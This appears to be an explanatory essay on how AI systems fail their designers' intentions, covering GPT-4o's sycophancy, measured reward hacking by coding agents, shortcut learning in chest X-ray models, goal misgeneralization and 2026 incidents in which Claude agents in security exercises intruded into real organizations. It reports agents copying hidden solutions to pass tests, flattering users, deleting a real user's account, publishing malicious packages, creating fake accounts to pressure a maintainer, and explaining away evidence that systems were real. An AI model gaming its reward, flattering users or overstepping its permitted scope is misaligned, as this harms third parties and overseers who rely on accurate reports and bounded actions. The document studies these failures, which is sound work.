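*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* examines more generally when a proxy is safe to optimize. It defines two rewards as unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. When a program may choose any strategy, including any random mixture of actions, two rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant, and a constant reward gives no guidance. Useful unhackable pairs always exist if the program is limited to a finite set of strategies, so a proxy that is unsafe in general can be safe for a system with few options.

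### Why GPT-4o flattered its users

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a language model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company thinks this happened. Training uses several reward signals, which reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal was often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. This and other changes had each looked beneficial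 alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. The model did well on the standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve releases measured flattery. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. One measure in such trials is the share of thumbs-up ratings, so the trial partly measured what training had just rewarded. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the good evaluation and trial results, and later called this the wrong decision.

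Stanford's notes similarly criticize internet companies that maximize clicks, because what people do by reflex is a poor guide to their long-term goals. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher, went further after the GPT-4o episode. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes him as writing that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### How often do current models hack their rewards?

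Researchers now measure reward hacking directly, mostly in AI agents that write software. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests. It counted a pass as reward hacking only if the record showed that the agent used a specific method to bypass or manipulate the test or misrepresent its work, that it chose to do so knowingly (unless the act was deceptive in itself), and that the act was connected to the grade. An agent that put its work in the wrong file and passed anyway did not count, because the grader was too lenient.

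The largest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of tasks from real software projects. A task counts as hacked in the table if any passing attempt at it was hacked:

| Model | Passed tasks examined | Tasks with confirmed reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Anthropic Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Anthropic Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| OpenAI GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
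| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

The agents mostly cheated by finding and copying the official solution, which was sometimes in the project's version history in the test environment. On a different benchmark, the user had revealed the first six characters of the correct answer, and the agent cheated by making up a constant that produced a result beginning with those characters.

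The rates cover only tasks that the models passed, so a task drops out of the count if a model stops cheating on it and then fails. This explains little of the fall at Anthropic, because Fable 5 had cheated on 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. A more serious problem is that Luo and colleagues used records from existing test runs, in which agents did not all have the same access to the internet or to version histories, so they do not credit the fall to better-behaved models. The verdicts also came from language models. Two of the researchers checked 39 cases by hand, and the language models' verdicts matched theirs in all 31 cases where the two researchers agreed.

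Rates from other tests vary just as much. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 reward-hacked at a rate of 30.4% on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another. The agent could see the scoring program in the first set, which may explain part of the difference. On the tool-use tasks of the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 text games and found that a model's exploit rate in one setting did not predict its behavior in another.

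For this reason *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how AI evaluations fail, advises against combining such figures into one rate. It argues that a sound report should state what it counts, whether the system could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, how the researchers decided what was an exploit, and whether the behavior continued after they closed the loophole. The survey does treat one comparison as suggestive evidence. On the same benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. This fits the idea that training against an imperfect reward encourages exploits, but it comes from a single family of models.

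### Does better measurement solve the problem?

One reply is that a bad proxy is an ordinary engineering mistake that designers can fix by measuring the goal better or by asking people. After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling.

The health-care software is good evidence for this reply, because changing the target removed most of the measured bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later described a method that could identify cost as a distorted target, and help choose a fairer one, from the records of 1,024 patients rather than millions. But these repairs were possible because hospitals already had a more direct measure of health than cost. That measure, a count of conditions, is also a proxy. It includes only the conditions doctors diagnose, so it may understate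 illness among people who see doctors less often.

Human feedback has a more mixed record, and the thumbs-up ratings that contributed to GPT-4o's flattery are one example. People also cannot rate every answer during training, so developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. The reward model then becomes a proxy that the first program can exploit. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight public reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one that exploited a weakness in how such models judge. The models' average rates of choosing the good answer ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Each model did poorly on at least one kind of exploit, and one chose the good answer only 21% of the time on an exploit called "hedge stripping." The largest model did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of exploit.

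Closing loopholes one at a time can work, but someone has to check for new ones. Luo and colleagues repaired a SWE-Bench Pro task by blocking the route an agent had used to reach the hidden answer. The repair seemed complete because the old exploit failed when they replayed it. But in one of seven new attempts, the agent read the protected material from a copy the repair had missed. After they removed that copy and ran more attempts, one agent passed honestly and none reached the answer.

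## What goes wrong when the world differs from the training data?

A system with the right target can still do harm, because it learns how to reach that target from a limited set of examples. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. It can occur when a hospital buys a new camera, or when a school installs a gun detector in a hallway darker than any in the training pictures.

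Ordinary testing often misses the problem. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and then test it on the part they set aside. This shows whether the model has merely memorized its examples. But any peculiarity of the data appears in both parts, so a model that relies on it will do well on the test.

### The chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, can kill within hours if untreated. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a thin tube that is easy to see on an X-ray.

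In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, to recognize collapsed lungs and other conditions. A radiologist on the team reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. He then labeled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible.

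The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with the condition gets a higher score than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect network gets 1. The network's AUC was 0.87 for all collapsed lungs, 0.94 for those with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. Because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

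The drain is an example of a *spurious correlation*, a pattern that helps with prediction in the data but is not reliably connected to what people want to detect. Looking for the drain worked well in this collection. In an emergency department, however, the software would be most useful before treatment, when few patients would have a drain, so 0.77 would be a better guide to performance than 0.87. The study used stored images, so the network harmed nobody, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warn that a regulator could approve a similar product based on its overall score.

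Later systems learned from X-rays paired with radiologists' written reports, which contain more information than a list of diagnoses, but this did not remove the shortcut of treating a chest drain as a sign of a collapsed lung. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six of these systems. Five were better at detecting collapsed lungs when a drain was present. The sixth was not, but it was hardly better than guessing at reading chest X-rays in general. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) looked inside one of the five and found that a drain raised the model's confidence in a collapsed lung even when the patient did not have one.

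### What an average hides

A good average can hide a bad result even without a misleading clue like the drain. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the test data, and a trained model is wrong about 2% of its members. The other 5% of the data come from a second group, for which the error is 30%. The average error is:

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.9% + 1.5% = 3.4%

Now suppose a city where the two groups are equal in number starts to use the same program:

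0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 1% + 15% = 16%

The average is almost five times as high only because the mix of people is different. The trained model and the risk to a member of either group are unchanged.

The average also gives developers little reason to help the smaller group. Reducing the larger group's error from 2% to 1% lowers the first average by 0.95 percentage points, while reducing the smaller group's error from 30% to 12% lowers it by only 0.9.

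*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru (2018), is the best-known study of such disparities. It tested three commercial programs that classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. According to Stanford's notes, gaps like this usually arise because some groups are underrepresented in the data, and all the companies significantly narrowed theirs after the study. Publishing error rates for each group, rather than only an average, apparently prompted them to act.

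As with the hiring program, however, more data on the neglected group is not always the right repair. Earlier research found that programs detect collapsed lungs less well in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) examined whether chest drains, which were not equally common in men and women, could be responsible. It reports a significant gap between the sexes when the data had their natural mix of drains, but not when the researchers balanced the drains. Much of the apparent sex gap was therefore due to the drains. Sourget and colleagues found only small gaps by sex and race in the newer systems, apart from erratic results for Asian patients, of whom there were few. The gaps between age groups were larger.

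A model can also do worse on some forms of a medical condition than on others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, presumably those a doctor would most want help with.

A more extreme case appeared in November 2026. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested programs that look at an X-ray and answer questions in words. They chose 6,048 X-ray questions so that men and women, three age bands and seven conditions were all equally represented, and so that the correct answer was "yes" exactly half the time. One program answered "no" to nearly everything. The other four gave these results:

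| Program | Overall accuracy | Infiltrations found | Collapsed lungs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 69.8% | 60% | 38% |
| Lingshu-7B | 62.0% | 59% | 67% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 53.4% | 64% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 51.8% | 40% | 0% |

HuatuoGPT found more infiltrations (hazy areas in the lung) than any other model, but it missed all 432 collapsed lungs. It did not express doubt, and often wrote that the lungs were "well-expanded." In a second collection, where radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung, HuatuoGPT and Qwen both missed all 432, including the 144 largest.

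The overall scores of these two programs were some warning, since guessing would get 50%. MedGemma's score is more misleading, because MedGemma was the most accurate program overall yet found far fewer collapsed lungs than Lingshu. It found 95% of the cases of atelectasis, in which part of the lung loses its air, but only by reporting atelectasis in 68% of the X-rays that did not show it.

Larger size and more medical training helped some models but not others. A version of Qwen with ten times as many adjustable numbers found only 19 of the 432 collapsed lungs (4.4%), while a larger version of MedGemma found 56.5%, up from 37.7%. HuatuoGPT and Lingshu are both versions of Qwen with additional medical training, but only Lingshu learned to report collapsed lungs. Kale and Bajwa could detect the condition from the failing programs' internal calculations, so those calculations contained at least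 some of the necessary information, but the programs' answers did not reflect it. All of these are open models of modest size, and leading commercial systems might do better.

### Equal on the test, different in use

As in the hiring example, programs with the same test score can behave differently in use. This can happen even if their design and training data are identical, because training begins with random numbers, determined by a setting called the random seed. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet pictures, on distorted ones, and on ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in varied positions and settings.

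They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier that had first learned from a much bigger collection of pictures. The table gives the average accuracy of the copies, with the standard deviation, a measure of how much they differed, in brackets:

| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
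| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies had nearly identical scores on the ordinary test, but their scores varied about twenty times as much on pixelated pictures. A copy's ordinary score was also a poor predictor of its score on distorted pictures. D'Amour and colleagues call this *underspecification*. The training data and the test don't determine which of many equally good programs the developers will get, and those programs differ in ways that matter later.

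BiT's results are good evidence that broader training reduces the problem. It was almost three times as accurate as ResNet-50 on pixelated pictures and twice as accurate on ObjectNet, although its larger network may explain some of the improvement. Its results were also more consistent on ObjectNet, where two copies of BiT gave different answers for 25% of pictures on average, compared with 51% for ResNet-50. But the seed still affected BiT's results, and the BiT copies varied more than the ResNet-50 copies on pictures with altered contrast.

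Underspecification needs a different fix from the chest drain problem. Chest drains did predict collapsed lungs in ChestX-ray14, so a program that ignored them would probably have scored worse on the ordinary test. To get such a program, developers would have had to accept a lower score or change the data. With underspecification, a better program may already be among those that score equally well, and developers need an additional test to find it.

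D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical software. They made ten versions of a program that detects diabetic eye disease in pictures of the retina, again changing only the random start of the last stage of training. The versions differed more on pictures from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of them had nearly the same confidence on all four familiar camera types, but not on the fifth. Ten versions of a skin-disease program also varied in how well they worked for different skin types. For one skin type, the variation was hard to explain by chance alone, though the researchers describe this result as exploratory.

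An audit of one version of a model may not hold for the next, even if both were trained on the same data. For example, a hospital might check a program for disparities, and the manufacturer might then retrain it and produce a version with disparities that the old one did not have.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

In most of these examples, a program does badly by giving wrong answers. A program that takes actions can also remain highly competent in a new situation but pursue something its designers did not want. *Goal Misgeneralization* uses its title as the term for this failure, and limits the term to cases in which the feedback during training was correct. The boat that circled the lagoon is not an example of goal misgeneralization, because its reward was wrong.

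The paper's main example is a program that had to visit colored spheres in a particular order in a three-dimensional virtual world. It received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, another character that knew the order often led the way, and the program learned to follow that character.

The researchers then replaced the guide with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The program still followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though the penalties were among its inputs. It had learned to follow the guide, which had worked as well in training as learning to find the right order.

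When the researchers instead turned the program's view upside down, it got stuck. That was also a failure to cope with an unfamiliar situation, but a less serious one, because a program that does nothing receives few penalties. The program that followed the bad guide did far worse than one that moved at random, because it could still steer around obstacles and keep up with its partner, and so it reached the wrong places efficiently.

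The researchers use "goal" to describe behavior. They say a program has a goal if it performs the corresponding task well, and they don't claim that it has a desire or stores the goal anywhere. They also require that the program be able to do the intended task in the new situation, since otherwise the failure might only be a lack of skill.

Something similar happened with Gopher, a language model with 280 billion adjustable numbers. Researchers gave it ten example conversations about sums with two unknowns, such as j + o − 6, in which the computer prompts the user for the unknown values and then gives the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" All ten examples had included questions to the user, so they were consistent both with asking only for missing values and with always asking something before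 answering.

More varied training can fix such a problem when designers know what to vary. In a simple game, a program gained points for apples and lost points when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. One version was trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always around. In 200-step games, it kept gathering shields after the monsters were gone and collected fewer apples than it could have. A version trained on 100-step games, which included the later period without monsters, did not make this mistake.

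It is hard to anticipate which constant feature of the training data will change. The designers of Alice's scheduling assistant, for example, would probably not have thought to include a pandemic in its training data. The paper's examples are also weak evidence of how common goal misgeneralization is, because the researchers designed many of them to produce it.

It can be hard to tell whether a real failure belongs in this category. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps its training had included few harmful questions, so that it learned to be informative whatever the question. But OpenAI had told the people who rated the model's answers to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the feedback caused the failure.

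### The missing user

A test can also leave out the person who will use the system. Bean and colleagues studied this in a randomized experiment with 1,298 members of the public, published as a preprint in 2025 and later in *Nature Medicine*. The researchers describe the design in *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, an article published by the vaccine alliance Gavi. Each participant read a short description of a common medical situation, then had to say what condition might explain the symptoms and where they should seek help. Some had to use one of three widely available chatbots, and the others could use whatever they normally would at home.

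Language models on their own identified the correct medical condition in 94.9% of the scenarios, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026). People with a chatbot were also less likely to identify the condition than people without one, and no better at choosing where to seek help. This second comparison is more informative, because the alternative to a chatbot is usually a search engine or common sense, not a chatbot used perfectly.

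*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes a problem it calls the *preformulation gap*. Test questions usually present a patient's case with the relevant facts already selected. A real patient has a worry and a story, which a doctor has to turn into a medical case by asking questions. A test that starts from the finished case cannot show whether a chatbot can do this.

*MedRoundsQA* (2026) supports the explanation. It examined 943 failed consultations between simulated patients and three language models (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash). In 30% of these consultations, the model never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a disease ran in the family. The paper also found that stronger models failed less often but in the same ways.

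Telling a model about its typical mistakes helps only somewhat. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) tested six models, some of them newer, with instructions not to guess at a patient's condition and to wait for the patient to finish each step of a procedure before moving to the next. On average, the models still made at least one error in 47.5% of their answers.

A test that differs from real use can make a system look worse than it is, as well as better. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, doctors wrote 60 cases to test a health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) then tested other recent models with both exam-style questions and messages written as a patient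 might write them, and concluded that the exam format accounted for part of such failures.

Users with medical training sometimes do much better. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 medical students, in which those with a language model gave the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. But *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a pilot trial in which teams of students handled simulated emergencies, found no improvement in speed or accuracy. Teams often paused to consult the model and left the decision to it. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team that had the model chose a wrong answer.

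The most realistic recent test involved 98 patients at a Boston clinic, who described their symptoms to a Google chatbot up to five days before an appointment. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the chatbot's suggestions included the eventual diagnosis in more than half of the cases. Doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the study had no comparison group and Google's parent company paid for it. The results are encouraging for chatbots supervised by doctors, but they do not show what happens when patients use one without a doctor.

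### When the system changes its own data

The differences between the world and the training data described so far had causes unrelated to the system, but in a *feedback loop*, the system's own output changes the data it later receives.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to decide which X-rays a radiologist should check for a collapsed lung, and 100 patients have the condition. The program flags 60 of them, and the radiologist confirms all 60. Doctors find another 10 some other way. The hospital records the remaining 30 as normal.

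If the hospital tests the program against those records, the program will seem to have found 60 of 70 collapsed lungs (86%), when it really found 60 of 100. If the manufacturer uses the records to train the next version, 30 collapsed lungs will be labeled "normal," all of a kind that the first version tended to miss. The next version may then miss more of them, and the records will show fewer mistakes than there were.

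More data of this sort would make things worse, because the program influences which mistakes people find. The hospital could break this feedback loop by having radiologists check a random sample of the X-rays that the program did not flag.

A loop can also arise when a system changes the world and not just the records. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a program that earned rewards by chopping down trees in a simple virtual world and kept learning while it did so. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best strategy was to leave some alone. At first the program chopped so poorly that there were usually ten trees, and any improvement in its chopping brought more reward. Its early experience therefore didn't distinguish chopping sustainably from chopping as fast as possible.

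As the program became more skilled, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of the world it was running in. Its reward fell almost to zero and stayed there for a long time. It eventually learned to leave the trees alone when six or fewer remained, but only because the researchers had let an occasional tree grow back on bare ground. Without this regrowth, the program still drove the trees to extinction and could not recover.

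## What happens when an AI agent is wrong about where it is acting?

When a program misreads an X-ray, a doctor may catch the mistake before anyone acts on it. An AI agent takes actions over many steps, such as running commands or sending messages, and it acts on its own mistakes, sometimes for hours before a person looks. In 2026, agents running on Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organizations' computers during security exercises that should have stayed inside a simulation.

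Anthropic runs these exercises before releasing a model to measure how well it can attack computers, so they run without the safeguards that block hacking in the released products. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. An outside firm, Irregular, built the exercises that went wrong. Anthropic told each model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error that neither company had noticed left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look for the flag.

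Anthropic began checking its own test runs after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had escaped from a test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents Anthropic found in a review of 141,006 runs. The company discovered a fourth in August, and a search of about 481 million records found no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organizations by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

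### What the models did

| Claude model | Problem with the exercise | Harm | Response to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (early version) | The model cut off its own target by accident, and the command for giving up did not work | Entered an outsider's system, changed its settings and read one person's personal information | Treated the system as part of the exercise until its budget ran out |
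| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The fictional company had nearly the same name as a real one | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted a user's account | Recognized that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Internal research model | The target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Entered one outside organization's system and downloaded files | Concluded that the internet was a replica, but stopped much later when it recognized a real company |
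| Mythos 5 | The model may have had no intended way to solve it | Published a malicious software package and entered a security firm's live database | Explained the signs away and continued until the session ended |

The account Opus 4.7 deleted belonged to a user of the real company's application, who had no connection to the exercise. When Anthropic later asked the model about the run, it replied that it had probably deleted a real record and should have stopped as soon as it reached a live system.

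Fifteen outside systems installed Mythos 5's package before the repository removed it, less than an hour after publication. Anthropic believes that all fifteen belonged to security companies that routinely install new packages to check them for malware. This limited the damage, but only by luck, because anyone could have installed the package.

### The first diagnosis

In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the "harness and operational failure" and less on the models' alignment. A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools, and alignment means a model reliably acts as people intend. Anthropic had good reasons for this view. It had given the models false information, and security exercises often include realistic details, so those details were not clear evidence that a target was real. The models had also pursued only the task they were given. Claude had used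 a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to get out of their test.

Mythos 5 was the hardest case to fit into this account. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay." It then concluded that it must be in a simulation, partly because it did not recognize the certificates securing its connections and partly because the date was in 2026. Both the certificates and the date were genuine. A model's training data end before its release, so it can mistake the true date for a false one. This is a form of distribution shift.

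Anthropic said in July that Mythos 5 had gone to lengths that fell short of ideal behavior. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) had attributed the incidents to an operational failure and two alignment problems, though the investigation was still under way.

### The evidence that changed the diagnosis

In September, Anthropic named the two problems *biased reasoning*, interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify an action, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The company also acknowledged relying too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs.

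Its researchers first showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run on its own. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly described the evidence that way in only 1% of its steps. Some of this difference is reasonable, because a model told that its surroundings are staged should need more evidence to conclude that they are real. The researchers also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. By step 250 of 1,881, the share had fallen to about 15%. The instructions had not changed, so they cannot explain the drop.

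To test whether the model's stated belief affected what it did, the researchers returned to the point just before Mythos 5 committed to the plan, changed what it had last seen, and let it continue. When they added signs that the network was real, the model wrote in 88% of attempts that its target might be real, up from about 11%. But it acted outside the exercise in about 45% of attempts either way. In one of those attempts, it noted that it might be dealing with the real repository and was "proceeding regardless."

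When told bluntly that the machine was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of attempts it looked for a simulated way to do so. When reminded that only the systems named in the task were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of attempts if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. Anthropic suspects that the model's own continued activity made it more likely to keep going, and found the same pattern in the two other incidents it examined closely.

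For Opus 4.7, the crucial mistake was about permission. Asked whether the company was real, it said yes in 89% of its answers, but it also said in 75% that it was authorized to enter the system. When the researchers asked who had given the authorization, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The reruns fit these answers:

| Change to the record | Opus 4.7 continued to access the real system |
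|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Added proof that the company was real | 67% |
| Added notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Added order from the operator not to access it | 0% |

Most of what remained after the notice was reading rather than attempts to change anything or break in.

In July, Anthropic cited the research model's case as grounds for cautious optimism, because the model was the newest of the three then under review and the only one that had stopped by itself. Later replays made the case much less reassuring. When researchers replayed the run from the moment the model recognized a real company, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of attempts. If every ten steps carried the same independent chance of stopping, the model would stop within 100 steps about 43% of the time. But if a model that continues once tends to keep continuing, it might never stop. Anthropic does not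 know which assumption is closer to the truth.

Other results support part of the first diagnosis. When the researchers told the research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times. Some of what looks like a determination to win by any means therefore came from exercises that offered no way to stop.

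Anthropic also tried to read the models' internal calculations with tools that translate them into words. Mythos 5 explicitly described its environment as simulated at 234 steps, but at 44 of those steps the tools' output suggested that the environment was real. The company considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce made-up explanations.

### The replication and its limits

Because reruns start from a record in which the model has already gone wrong, Anthropic built new exercises to see how models behave from the beginning. Another AI system simulated the internet and the people on it. In one type of exercise, a model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted limits. The researchers counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person, planting malicious software or breaking into an outsider's system.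 In another type, a model could not finish an ordinary programming task without crossing the boundary of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it runs.

| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
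| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did much better than Mythos 5 in the security exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or Opus 4.7. This suggests that Mythos 5 was unusually bad rather than that each generation improves. The results for ordinary work look more like steady progress. Anthropic warns against using the tests to rank the models precisely.

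Its other caveats are substantial. The simulating system actively tried to provoke bad behavior, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give, and nobody knows how often real work presents a model with an impossible task and unclear limits. Language models did most of the grading. The most important caveat is that whenever a model did something severely harmful, it had written that the situation was fake in some way, which was true in the replication. In 24% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model believed that the infrastructure was real but that the people on it were bots or actors. A model that behaves badly only when it correctly recognizes a simulation might be harmless elsewhere, but Mythos 5 had also concluded that its situation was fake when it was acting on the real internet.

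Training may explain why an agent mistakes a real environment for a simulated one. Many of the environments in which Claude models train are simulations, so "this is simulated" is usually a correct guess there. Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore favor this guess whenever they are uncertain. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive conduct by claiming that a website or application was fake.

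Anthropic also now regrets its choice of which version of Mythos 5 to release. It trained two versions, one of which practiced on tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason and earned a reward only for accepting failure. Anthropic released the other version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the practice made the model lazy. In a later experiment, a version with more of this practice averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic found no single root cause, though it suspects that reward hacking during training explains much of the difference between models in the sandbox test.

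### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the company whose models did the damage. METR agreed to investigate the incidents independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to records and staff, but has apparently not published its findings yet. A separate METR review from October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication.

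The best independent evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that had its own incident with Mythos 5 in July. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test's scope that affected real people and organizations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

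AISI's researchers then ran simulated versions of the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 frequently gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Anthropic found something similar in its reruns. Models from other companies also behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

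Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models do better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the possible explanations are better training and greater awareness of being tested. If awareness is the reason, good test results may not carry over to real use. Newer models do not always do better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors did.

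### A false description and a poor response to evidence

Meta disclosed a similar incident during a test of one of its models, and Google confirmed one involving Gemini, as The Indian Express reported in September 2026. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to treating these cases as the same. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, he points out that OpenAI's agents found a way out of their containment, Anthropic and Meta connected their tests to the internet by accident, and AISI did so on purpose. He thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes Anthropic's problem to the supply chain for evaluations, since a single partner built all four exercises.

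These explanations cover how the models reached real companies and why nobody stopped them, but not how the models behaved once they had evidence of where they were. The exercises' formal model described a sealed network on which every machine was a permitted target. That description, which people supplied, was false, so there was a gap between the formal model and the world. There was also a gap between what the designers wanted and what the trained model did, because they surely wanted it to notice that it had reached a real company and stop.

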